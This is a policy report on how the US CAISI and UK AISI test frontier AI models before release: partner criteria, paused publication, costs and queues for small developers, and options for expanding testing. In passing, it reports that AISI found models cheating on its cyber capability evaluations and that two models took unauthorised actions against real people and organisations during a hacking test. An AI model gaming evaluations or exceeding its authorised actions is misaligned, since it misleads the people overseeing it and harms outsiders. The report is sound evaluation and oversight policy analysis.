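The order contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that without criteria, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

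The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does. It also proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable.

The government says it is withholding the messages about partners because they would expose customer lists. That may justify hiding the names, but it doesn't explain why the criteria have to be secret. Small organisations also lose out as users of AI. If officials pick partners from large labs' customer lists, they will probably never consider a university group or startup that isn't a customer. A small developer entering the process would have to suggest partners without knowing who is acceptable.

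### Who may publish the results

The public terms don't specify whether a developer may publish the government's findings, or whether the government needs the developer's consent to publish them. Some disclosure is possible, since Anthropic and OpenAI have written publicly about how AISI and CAISI helped them find and fix weaknesses.

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Rivalry may also have played a part, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work that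 CAISI was already doing. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, also describes a debate in Washington over who should oversee such assessments.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a 30 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains the full text. Budd supported the NSA's role in protecting infrastructure but asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help future researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

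The halt was only partial at first. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 date from July, and officials may have made an exception for these models because both are Chinese. By 8 November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

CAISI's partner companies can still get private feedback. A small developer without an agreement has only the published reports, which give it scores to compare with its own and methods to copy. For example, any lab with a coding model could check it for the gap that CAISI found in GLM-5.2's refusals. Without new reports from CAISI, small labs will compare their models with increasingly old ones, though AISI still publishes, which reduces the problem.

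Security is a much stronger reason to withhold detailed scores than to withhold general advice on running a sound test, which is what small developers need most.

### Does a finding bind the developer?

Formally, neither institute's findings oblige a developer to change or delay a model. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licensing requirement without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have stopped it.

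The government has other powers, though. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, while the Center for American Progress says it removed the models from public access altogether. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 launch. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, concludes that the administration has created a de facto licensing system.

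That seems a fair description of the pressure on the largest labs, but it's less clear that it applies to small ones. The centre doesn't show that a CAISI test led to the controls, and the government has little reason to restrict a modest model. But if a test of a small lab's model turned up something alarming, officials might ask the lab to hold back the weights, and a lab that depended on federal grants would find it hard to refuse.

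Going without a test may also put a developer at a disadvantage. Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan they worried that customers would prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some didn't know whether they could submit open weights.

### A ten-person lab with finished weights

Suppose a lab with ten staff has finished training a model and wants to publish the weights, and CAISI agrees to test it for 30 days. Neither institute has published what a test costs a developer, so all the figures here are assumptions, including an average cost of $200,000 a year per employee.

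| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hosting | Two servers, each with eight H100 chips, for 30 days at $2 per chip-hour | $23,040 |
| Security check | A fixed fee for an outside specialist | $15,000 |
| Legal review | 40 hours at $600 an hour | $24,000 |
| Engineering | 58 working days at $800 a day | $46,400 |
| Total | | $108,440 |

One server runs the version meant for release and the other runs a version without refusal training. Two engineers each spend ten working days preparing both versions and writing instructions. During the 22 working days of the test, one engineer helps the testers full time and another helps half time. Afterwards, one of them spends five days on the results.

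The total is about 5% of the lab's yearly payroll, which is painful but affordable for a startup with investors. A university group might have to take the money from a grant meant for something else. If CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, the lab could skip the hosting and the security check, and the cost would fall to about $70,000.

The delay could hurt the lab more. If the weights are ready on 1 March and the contract takes four weeks, the test runs from 29 March to 28 April. With a week to study the results, the lab can publish on 5 May at the earliest, 65 days after the weights were ready. By then it will have paid about $356,000 in salaries, though most of the staff can work on other things. Meanwhile, a competitor may release a better model. Kimi K3 appeared a month after GLM-5.2.

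These figures apply only if the test finds nothing serious. If the lab has to filter its data and train again, the new training run could easily cost more than everything in the table.

A large company already has most of what the lab would have to buy. It runs a secure API for its customers, keeps versions of its models without safeguards for its own testers, and employs lawyers and security staff. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI on classified military systems, so it presumably has staff with security clearances. Companies with a standing CAISI agreement can reuse the terms for each new model. The ten-person lab could save on legal fees by asking CAISI for the same terms, but its lawyer would have to see them first.

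## How many developers could the institutes serve, and how long would the queue be?

Neither institute publishes how many models it can test in a year, how many requests it receives or how long developers wait. Based on staff numbers, CAISI could perhaps complete about 40 light tests or a dozen thorough ones a year, and AISI somewhat more. Large labs alone could fill most of those slots. If they also had priority, small developers might wait more than half a year for their tests to start.

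### Money and staff

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million | £66 million |
| Staff | Not published, perhaps about 30 | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Director | Acting | Interim |
| Computing power | Amount not published | Priority access to public supercomputers |

CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News. The British figures come from AISI's *About* page, which lists the public computing programme at more than £1.5 billion. AISI also funds outside research, so not all of its money pays for testing. The EU's AI Office isn't comparable because developers can't apply to it for a test and contractors build many of its evaluations.

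Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports a smaller gap, with AISI getting almost six times CAISI's funding. The gap is smaller mostly because this comparison includes a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million spread over 2025 and 2026, so CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026. That fiscal year ended in September, and the loan has presumably run out.

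A search found no published headcount for CAISI, but Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. If that refers to AISI's 100 or so technical staff, CAISI has roughly 30 people. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that each technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computers.

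The federal budget suggests a lower number. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* counts the equivalent of 82 full-time staff for all of NIST's AI work in 2026. CAISI gets about a fifth of the AI money, so it would have about 16 people if staff were divided in proportion to funding. Thirty people is a reasonable guess, though it could easily be ten too high or too low.

### Who is in charge, and what else they do

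CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026 after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to a letter from Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) to the commerce secretary. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials, a tenth of the staff if CAISI has 30, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

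Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was testing models as before despite the turmoil, and that it still had some of the strongest technical people in Washington. But a small developer's request for a test would fall outside CAISI's routine, and an acting director who also has to run all of NIST may be slow to approve it. AISI has only an interim director too, although its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

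Testing is only part of either institute's job. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI, which include helping American businesses adopt AI and tracking competition with China. AISI also publishes a lot of research. Its *Blog* carried 16 posts between early July and late October 2026, only about a quarter of them mainly about how particular models behaved. AISI doesn't publish every test, so the posts are a poor measure of how its staff spend their time, but they suggest that many of the 100 are doing other things.

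### What one test uses up

Specialists are probably the scarcest resource. NIST's interest form for CAISI seeks people in cybersecurity, biosecurity, structural biology and AI engineering, and they can't easily do each other's work. A protein model could wait months for the one structural biologist who understands it while the cybersecurity experts have time to spare.

Besides elicitation, much of the testers' work is reading. IFP explains that they must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, since the model may have guessed a correct answer or failed because the question was faulty. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its testers can't trust a score until they know how the model got it.

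Testers also have to repeat each task, because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models before it discovered the unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 28 July 2026. It contained the incident within about an hour, but the follow-up took far longer. AISI published changes to its testing security on 1 October, with more work still to do, and an analysis of the models' behaviour on 23 October. The staff who did that work presumably could not test anything else at the same time.

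AISI's 2024 targets ranged from a few days of calendar time for automated tests to several weeks for its deepest tier of testing. Arranging contracts and access takes additional time.

This is enough for a rough estimate of capacity, though all the numbers used here are assumptions. Suppose that half of CAISI's 30 staff and a quarter of AISI's 100 technical staff test particular models for 46 weeks a year, that a light test takes six people three weeks, and that a deep one takes ten people six weeks.

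| | Testers | Light tests a year | Deep tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 15 | 38 | 11 |
| AISI | 25 | 64 | 19 |

The public record offers only a loose check. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year, which is closer to the deep figure. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but that total covers all of the centre's work up to then, so it doesn't give an annual rate. In its budget submission, NIST expected CAISI to publish four rapid test reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027, or eight if Congress approved an increase. CAISI tests more models than it publishes reports on, so these numbers don't measure its capacity either.

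### What a cheap test can miss

A light test costs less partly because testers set lower limits on how many steps the model may take, how long it may run or how many tokens it may read and write. AISI explained in March 2026 that such limits keep tests affordable and comparable. Until recently the limits barely affected results, because most models got stuck early and did almost no better with higher limits.

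That has changed for the strongest models. AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, reports how models' results changed across compute budgets ranging from small to very large. It tracks how many tasks each model solved, how reliably and cheaply it did so, and how hard a task it could manage. The Decoder counted seven benchmarks, which covered hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

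On AISI's hacking tasks, models' success rose steadily with their token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25% but made no difference in healthcare. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack.

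The researchers also looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. The number of tokens needed grew roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. Models needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

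AISI summarises a model's hacking ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The best current models had a horizon of about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours when given 50 million. A government that ran only the cheaper test would underestimate the horizon by a factor of about seven.

AISI has checked the briefing's link between human time and tokens only in hacking and software, and the results varied a lot around the trend. It also can't yet reliably predict a model's performance with a large budget from its performance with a small one. If it could, an institute might get most of the benefit of a deep test for much less money. For now, the briefing says, "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," a line quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget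 tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

### Many light tests or a few deep ones

If an institute tests a model on the 78 hacking tasks, tries each ten times, and pays an average of $5 per million tokens, the bill would be at most $9,750 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or $195,000 with a limit of 50 million. The real bills would be lower, because a model stops when it solves a task and providers often discount text that a model reads repeatedly. A developer might also give the institute free access.

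In IFP's cost model for an expanded CAISI, computing takes up about 7% of the total budget. If CAISI spent the same share of $10 million, it would have about $680,000 a year, enough for about 70 of the cheaper hacking tests or three of the expensive ones. AISI's access to public supercomputers should help it test open-weight models, which it can run itself, but a closed model has to run on its developer's machines.

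More computers wouldn't remove all the delay. An institute can run ten attempts at once, but it can't split one long attempt among ten machines, because each step depends on the one before. People also have to read the longer records. AISI has released a free tool called optstop, which ends a test early when the results are already clear and continues when they are uncertain. The money saved on the clear cases can be spent on the uncertain ones.

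A light test may be less likely to underestimate a small developer's model than a large lab's. AISI found that newer frontier models gain the most from extra tokens, while weaker models have tended to level off early. A startup's modest chatbot that fails every hacking task with 2.5 million tokens might well still fail with 50 million. Testers could check this by rerunning only a few tasks with more tokens and seeing whether the score rises.

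A quick set of questions doesn't help much with open-weight models in dangerous fields. The university lab with the protein model wants to know what someone could make the model do after months of fine-tuning. The model is small and costs almost nothing to run, but the lab still needs a deep test because a specialist might need weeks to judge whether the proposed toxins would work.

### How many models might need a test

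Hugging Face hosts far more open models than the two institutes could test, and many are altered or compressed copies of other people's models. We found no current yearly count that separates new models from these copies, so any estimate of demand has to start from smaller groups.

The best available estimate is that at least 11 frontier models were released between April 2025 and April 2026. This is the number of models whose hacking results AISI used in its briefing. AISI chose them for a study and didn't present them as a full list. The pace has probably increased since then, because Anthropic and OpenAI released at least four models in September 2026 alone. If CAISI's five known partner companies together submitted two models a month, CAISI would receive 24 a year.

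Strong open-weight models add a few more. At least six came out between November 2025 and October 2026: Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Reflection's Beam. Five are from Chinese developers, who are unlikely to ask an American institute for a test. CAISI tests such models anyway, using the same staff who handle developers' requests.

It's harder to estimate how many small developers would ask for testing. Mistral, Cohere, Arcee AI, Nous Research, Ai2, EleutherAI, Apertus and Reflection are outside the known American agreements. If these eight developers each released two models a year, that would be 16 models, but only a few would be close enough to the frontier to interest CAISI. Suppose four are. No count of hazardous specialised models turned up, so suppose also that university labs and startups send in eight models a year in fields such as biology and chemistry.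 Small developers would then make 12 requests a year, bringing the total to 36.

That is only a guess, and it depends on what the institutes offer. Few small developers seem to apply now, because there is nowhere to apply. A published form with a promised reply date could easily double the number who do.

### An illustrative queue

No institute is known to run or publish a queue, so this hypothetical example illustrates how waiting times behave and doesn't describe CAISI or AISI. The institute can complete 40 tests a year, CAISI's estimated capacity for light tests, rounded up. It tests one model at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, and test lengths vary randomly around an average of 1.3 weeks.

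Queueing theorists call this a single-server queue. If R is the number of requests a year, the average time from request to result, in years, is

1 / (40 − R)

The formula follows from two facts. First, a newly arrived model has to wait for all the models already in the system and then for its own test, so its average total time is the length of a test multiplied by one more than the average number of models in the system. Second, Little's law, which holds for almost any queue in a steady state, says that this average number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each model spends in the system.

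| Requests a year | Average time from request to result | Models in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 weeks | 1 |
| 30 | 5 weeks | 3 |
| 36 | 13 weeks | 9 |
| 39 | 1 year | 39 |

The wait depends on spare capacity, which is 40 minus the number of requests. An increase from 20 requests to 30 adds less than three weeks to the wait, while an increase from 36 to 39 adds nine months. At 40 or more requests, the queue keeps growing.

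This makes the choice between light and deep tests more serious than it appears from the cost figures. Suppose the institute gets 36 requests a year and makes its tests about 8% longer, so that it completes 37 a year instead of 40. Developers get slightly better tests, but the average time from request to result rises from 13 weeks to a year. An institute could avoid this by keeping some testers idle much of the time, but that would be hard to defend to whoever sets its budget.

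### When large labs go first

So far we have assumed that every developer waits its turn. Now suppose that large labs send 24 of the 36 requests and go ahead of everyone else, but the institute finishes any test it has already started. This seems closer to how an institute would behave, since the large labs have the most capable models and fixed launch dates.

Without priority, the average wait before testing starts is about 12 weeks for everyone. If large labs get priority, they wait about 3 weeks and small developers wait about 29. The average across all 36 requests is still 12 weeks, so priority shortens the wait for large labs only by lengthening it for small developers.

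At 36 requests, the institute is busy 90% of the time, so a new arrival can expect to wait about 1.2 weeks for the current test to finish. Large labs take up 60% of the institute's time and wait only behind other large labs. Their expected wait is 1.2 weeks divided by the remaining 40%, or about 3 weeks. A small developer also waits behind other small developers and behind every large lab that arrives in the meantime. Its expected wait is those 3 weeks divided by the 10% of the institute's time left after serving everyone, or about 30 weeks.

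On average, the university lab with ten weeks until publication would get its result about 20 weeks after its paper came out. The ten-person lab with finished weights would pay more than $1.1 million in salaries while it waited, at the $200,000 a year per employee assumed earlier. Its staff could do other work in that time, but a competitor could release a better model.

### Where the illustration breaks down

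Some of these assumptions overstate the waits. If every test took the same time, the wait before testing would halve, to about 6 weeks without a priority system and about 15 weeks for small developers with one. A standard procedure could make test times more uniform, but surprising results would still deserve more time, and finding them is the reason for testing.

The assumption that one team tests one model at a time has little effect on when a small developer would get its result. Three teams that together completed 40 tests a year would each take about four weeks per test. A small developer behind the large labs would wait about 27 weeks for its test to start, instead of 29 with a single team, but the test would take longer, so the result would arrive at about the same time.

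Many developers would also release their models untested or stop applying once they heard how long the queue was, whereas the formula assumes that they all keep waiting. If half of the small developers gave up, the rest would wait about 10 weeks instead of 29. A short queue could therefore mean that the institute is serving small developers well, or that most of them have given up.

A queue this busy would also take years to settle at its long-run average. An institute that started with no backlog would have shorter waits at first, and its staff, its tests and the models would all have changed before waits reached that average.

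Other assumptions are too optimistic. Requests don't arrive independently, because rivals often launch close together. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models on 22 September 2026, and a group like that would delay everyone behind it. Governments also interrupt with urgent jobs. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the administration took them offline in June, and a job like that probably wouldn't wait for a startup's test to finish. If the institute also tested six strong open models a year on its own initiative, it would have 42 tests to do each year and capacity for 40. The large labs would still get through fairly quickly, but the small developers' queue would grow every year.

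The least realistic assumption is that a queue exists, because both institutes choose what to test and neither has promised to get to every request eventually. A small developer whose letter goes unanswered won't get any closer to a test by waiting.

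## Which models should come first, and how could more be tested?

The institutes can't test every model, so they should probably start with the strongest ones and keep a few places for small releases that can't be withdrawn, especially in biology. Free software, outside testers and bigger budgets could all make more testing possible, but so far none has given small developers a dependable way to get an independent test before release.

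### Why start with the strongest models

Dangerous abilities usually appear first in the strongest models, so testers are more likely to find something serious there. The results also give early warning about weaker models. Open models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so a government that learns in March what a closed model can do has a fair idea of what anyone may be able to download by autumn.

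The strongest models can do the most damage. Two of them took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's tests in July 2026. AISI has mostly chosen to test the strongest general-purpose models, and if it could run only ten tests a year, that choice would be hard to criticise.

The argument is weaker for closed models, though. A large company's own testers may find the same problems without the government's help, and the company can correct many faults after launch.

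### Why keep places for small releases

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend testing for dangerous abilities before deployment wherever the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. They also want developers to set capability thresholds in advance and to keep the option of rolling a model back or shutting it down. An open-weight developer loses both options once it releases the weights, so it depends much more heavily on testing before release.

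Specialised biology models are the clearest case for testing first. Many come from academic labs, which train them with little computing power, so an institute that looks only for large training runs will miss them. The worst outcome, an outbreak of a disease that spreads between people, could be as bad as anything a large chatbot might cause.

Most small releases don't warrant a place in government testing, however. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that a test should measure the risk a model adds beyond the tools a person already has. The tester should specify who the attacker is, which obstacle the model removes, and how that changes the speed, scale, reliability or secrecy of an attack, or the expertise it requires. Someone who can already download a similar chatbot gains almost nothing from another one, but a new protein model might greatly help someone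 whose earlier designs kept failing.

The AI Security Institute says open-weight models make AI more transparent, let many people probe them for faults and reduce market concentration. Making every open release wait for a test would lose some of these benefits, even when the model poses no unusual danger.

### Putting numbers on a test

A simple formula helps to compare these cases:

value of a test = chance of a serious finding × chance the developer acts on it × harm × share of the harm avoidable only before release

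The last term separates open models from closed ones. If a company could prevent 80% of the harm by fixing its hosted model after launch, only the other 20% would depend on testing beforehand. For open-weight models, the share that depends on testing beforehand is close to 100%. All the numbers in this illustration are assumptions, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Model | Chance of a serious finding | Chance the developer acts | Harm | Share avoidable only before release | Value |
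|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | 10% | 90% | 100 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Open-weight model | 2% | 90% | 100 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Open protein model from a university | 5% | 90% | 100 | 100% | 4.5 |
| Open chatbot much like existing ones | 2% | 90% | 5 | 100% | 0.09 |

The closed frontier model is five times as likely to have a serious problem as the ordinary open-weight model, but testing either one is worth the same. Testing the protein model is worth much more, and testing the copycat chatbot is worth very little.

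These scores change easily with the assumptions behind them. If the closed model could do three times as much harm, because it is more capable and has more users, its score would rise to 5.4 and it would be tested first. If its developer's own staff would have caught half of the problems anyway, its original score of 1.8 would fall to 0.9. The ordinary open-weight model would score 1.0 if its developer acted on only half of the findings, since a small developer that has spent its computing budget may be unable to retrain.

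The formula also leaves out how much work a test takes. The earlier capacity estimate assumed that a light test takes 18 person-weeks and a deep one 60. If the closed model needs a deep test and the ordinary open model only a light one, the open model offers more than three times as much value for each week of work. But a light test will miss some problems, and the protein model would probably need a deep one. The formula also doesn't count what a government learns for its own purposes, such as warning network defenders. Counting that would favour the strongest models.

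An institute could improve these odds by screening small releases before it tests any. Suppose 100 developers each send in a page describing their model's field, its release date and the closest model already available, and two of the 100 models have a serious problem. If a specialist picks ten for testing, including both of those, each test's chance of a serious finding rises from 2% to 20%, and its value from 1.8 to 18. If the specialist misses one of the two, each test is still worth 9. The screening might take a couple of weeks, which seems a better use of a biologist's time than testing another chatbot.

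No one can estimate the real inputs well, especially the chance of a serious finding, because governments have published so few tests. Still, the example gives a reason not to rank developers by size or computing power alone. A sensible policy might give most testing places to the strongest models and reserve perhaps one in ten for irreversible releases that a specialist has flagged.

### Three objections

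Reserving places for small developers would draw objections about subsidy, endorsement and licensing. A search found no open-source group or startup association with a public position on such a scheme. The closest evidence of their views is what smaller and open-source labs told Nolan about the White House framework.

The subsidy objection is that taxpayers would pay for work that private companies should do themselves. It applies most strongly to the companies that already get tests. OpenAI, which can easily afford its own testers, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. The objection is weaker for university labs, which don't operate for profit and may already receive public grants for their research.

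The public has an interest in both cases, because most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are not its developer's customers. But that justifies public money only for tests of serious dangers, and a startup that wants help improving its chatbot's accuracy should pay for it. An institute could also base its fees on revenue, so that a large company paid the full cost and a volunteer project paid nothing.

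Customers may treat a test as a seal of approval. Some of the labs that spoke to Nolan already feared losing customers to developers whose models had been tested. Giving more developers access would reduce that unfairness, but it could also lead more people to mistake a clean result for proof of safety.

Suppose 2% of open models have a serious problem, and a test catches 70% of those problems and never raises a false alarm. A clean result would then lower the chance that a model has a serious problem from 2% to about 0.6%.

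NIST faced a similar problem with its open evaluation programme. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the agency warned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets and tasks. A safety test would need a plainer notice that gives the date, the dangers covered and the access the testers had. For open weights, the notice could also include a digital fingerprint of the exact file, so that nobody could attach the result to an altered copy.

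Secrecy would undermine all of this. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that outsiders cannot verify the White House process and must take the word of officials and companies. An institute could publish a notice like this one and still keep its test questions secret.

The fear that review will amount to a licence is the hardest to dismiss. Executive Order 14409 rules out reading its review as a permit system, but the Center for American Progress argues that the administration has already created one in practice. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for a legally required review of frontier models before release, with an independent evaluation to decide whether each one is safe. Third Way would define frontier models by training volume and capability, which would exempt most small developers, at least at first.

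A voluntary scheme could also become compulsory in practice without any new law. If a university, an investor or a model-hosting site began to insist on a government test, small developers would need one to publish, and a queue of more than half a year would effectively be a ban. To prevent this, the institute could agree a date with each developer and, once it passed, confirm in writing that the developer was free to publish with or without a result. An investor could still insist on a test, but could no longer justify it by saying that the government was still deciding.

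### Ways to serve more developers

Even a well-designed queue would leave most developers without a government test. Four other approaches might help some of them.

| Approach | What it tests | Who pays | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Inspect software | Whatever tasks the developer loads | The developer, for staff and computing | Secret test material and an independent tester |
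| Scale AI as outside evaluator | Chemistry, in its first benchmark with CAISI | No published price | Deep tests in other fields |
| Federally funded research centres | Hacking skills, or more at a proposed new centre | The US government | A route that small developers can use directly |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Models that developers submit for audit | Companies that opt in | Tests of developers that stay out |

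#### Inspect

Inspect, which the AI Security Institute released for free in May 2024, is the only one of these that any developer can use today. A developer gives Inspect a set of tasks, a way of presenting them to the model and a rule for marking the answers. Inspect then runs the test and records the results.

Inspect saves a small lab from building its own testing system, and another lab can rerun the same test to check the scores. But the test is only as good as its tasks, which the developer has to find elsewhere, and AISI does not share its most sensitive ones.

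Public tasks also become less useful over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. They found that many tasks in these benchmarks no longer provide useful information about what new models can do. A smaller set of hard tasks still distinguishes between models, and recent gains have been concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk. A lab that runs an old benchmark in full could spend most of its effort on questions from which it learns little.

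A developer testing its own model also has a reason to stop once the scores seem acceptable. Inspect therefore suits a first check, and alarming scores would give a developer concrete evidence to cite in a letter to AISI or CAISI.

#### Scale AI and DualChem

The US institute came closest to offering small developers a test in February 2025, when it announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds data and evaluation tools. Builders "of all sizes" would be able to test their models with Scale voluntarily and, if they wished, share the results with a network of government institutes. The government would help design the tests and Scale would run them, so governments would not have to pay for a large testing operation of their own. Scale mentioned tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding, so it was not clear that the service would look for dangerous abilities.

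Scale announced the arrangement without a price or eligibility rules, and promised more details "in the coming weeks". No small developer is publicly known to have had a test under it. The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, about 20 months after the announcement, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject, and declined to give details of any other work with the centre.

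DualChem contains 600 questions whose answers could help with either ordinary research or making a harmful substance. Subjects include the design, synthesis and purification of molecules. Chemists wrote the questions to sound like real requests, with no stated bad intent, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. CAISI and other government experts helped decide what the benchmark should cover.

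Scale ran DualChem on more than 30 frontier models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that they answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average and that the best reached about 67%. Scale also measured how much a model helps people. Participants with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. They already knew some chemistry, so it's hard to tell how much a complete beginner would gain.

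The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. They were also worse than the experts at judging how serious the danger was. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough protection. For an open-weight developer, whose users can remove the refusals, the accuracy scores matter more.

A small lab would find these scores useful, but it probably can't produce them itself. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale withholds the test data so that models can't learn the answers. A developer would have to ask Scale or CAISI to run the test, and neither has published a way to make that request.

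Fenkell also said that Scale could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about. If it did, and opened them to all developers as it promised in 2025, the tests could become the quickest route for a startup with a language model. They would help the university lab with the protein model less, because specialists need to examine that model's designs. Scale also sells its services to AI companies, so the government would need rules for when Scale tests a model made by a customer or a customer's rival.

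#### Federally funded research centres

The US government funds research centres that outside organisations run on its behalf. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint some of them as assessors under Executive Order 14409. It names MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies that run the review. Those agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

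The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. This keeps the centres independent of AI companies but also means a startup can't simply hire one. A small developer would benefit only if an agency sent its model to a centre, which is unlikely for an open model or a biology model under the order's review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a more ambitious version, a new centre for the Department of Commerce that would evaluate models and study their security. It argues that the existing centres don't meet this need. For example, Carnegie Mellon's centre works mainly on defence, and the one that supports NIST works on cybersecurity. The two proposals are compatible, because a centre with the expertise to judge a hacking test may not be the right place to evaluate a protein model.

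The main attraction of a research centre is that it can pay higher salaries than CAISI. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government staff, and senior researchers can earn five times the cap or more. The federation estimates that a small version with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to Carnegie Mellon's centre, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

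Even the small version would probably cost more than CAISI does now. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up after their announcement, so if Commerce announced this one in January 2027, it might open in mid-2028. The federation wants the centre to evaluate models regularly and respond quickly to urgent concerns, but doesn't propose giving small developers a right to request a test.

#### An evaluation clearinghouse

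Small developers would gain more from a marketplace of private auditors if they could trust and afford the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to organise such a marketplace. The body would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that choose to take part, and assign auditors to models.

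Developers currently either test their own models or choose the firm that does, and a firm that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. If the clearinghouse matched auditors with developers, an auditor couldn't win more work by pleasing the developer. Small labs also wouldn't have to search for a qualified tester.

The fees could help small developers or shut them out, depending on who pays. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, and assuming 46 working weeks a year, staff would cost about $137,000 for a light test and $457,000 for a deep one. Few university labs could pay that. But if five large companies each paid $2 million a year into a common fund, it would cover about 70 light tests or 20 deep ones a year, and the clearinghouse could set some of the money aside for developers that pay little or nothing.

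Both the system and its fees are optional, so a developer with something to hide could stay out. Private auditors would also lack the classified knowledge that CAISI can use, unless the government shared it with them. The proposal dates from September 2026 and would need action from Congress.

### Money for more government testers

Expanding CAISI would be a simpler way to test more models, and both parties in Congress have shown some interest. The table scales up the earlier estimate that CAISI could complete about 38 light tests a year on $10 million, assuming that the number of tests grows in proportion to funding.

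| Source of the figure | Yearly amount | Status | Light tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 budget | $10 million | Enacted | 38 |
| Bill by Representative Jay Obernolte | $20 million | Approved in committee, June 2026 | About 75 |
| Administration's 2027 request | $28 million | Unsettled | About 105 |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | Withdrawn | About 380 |

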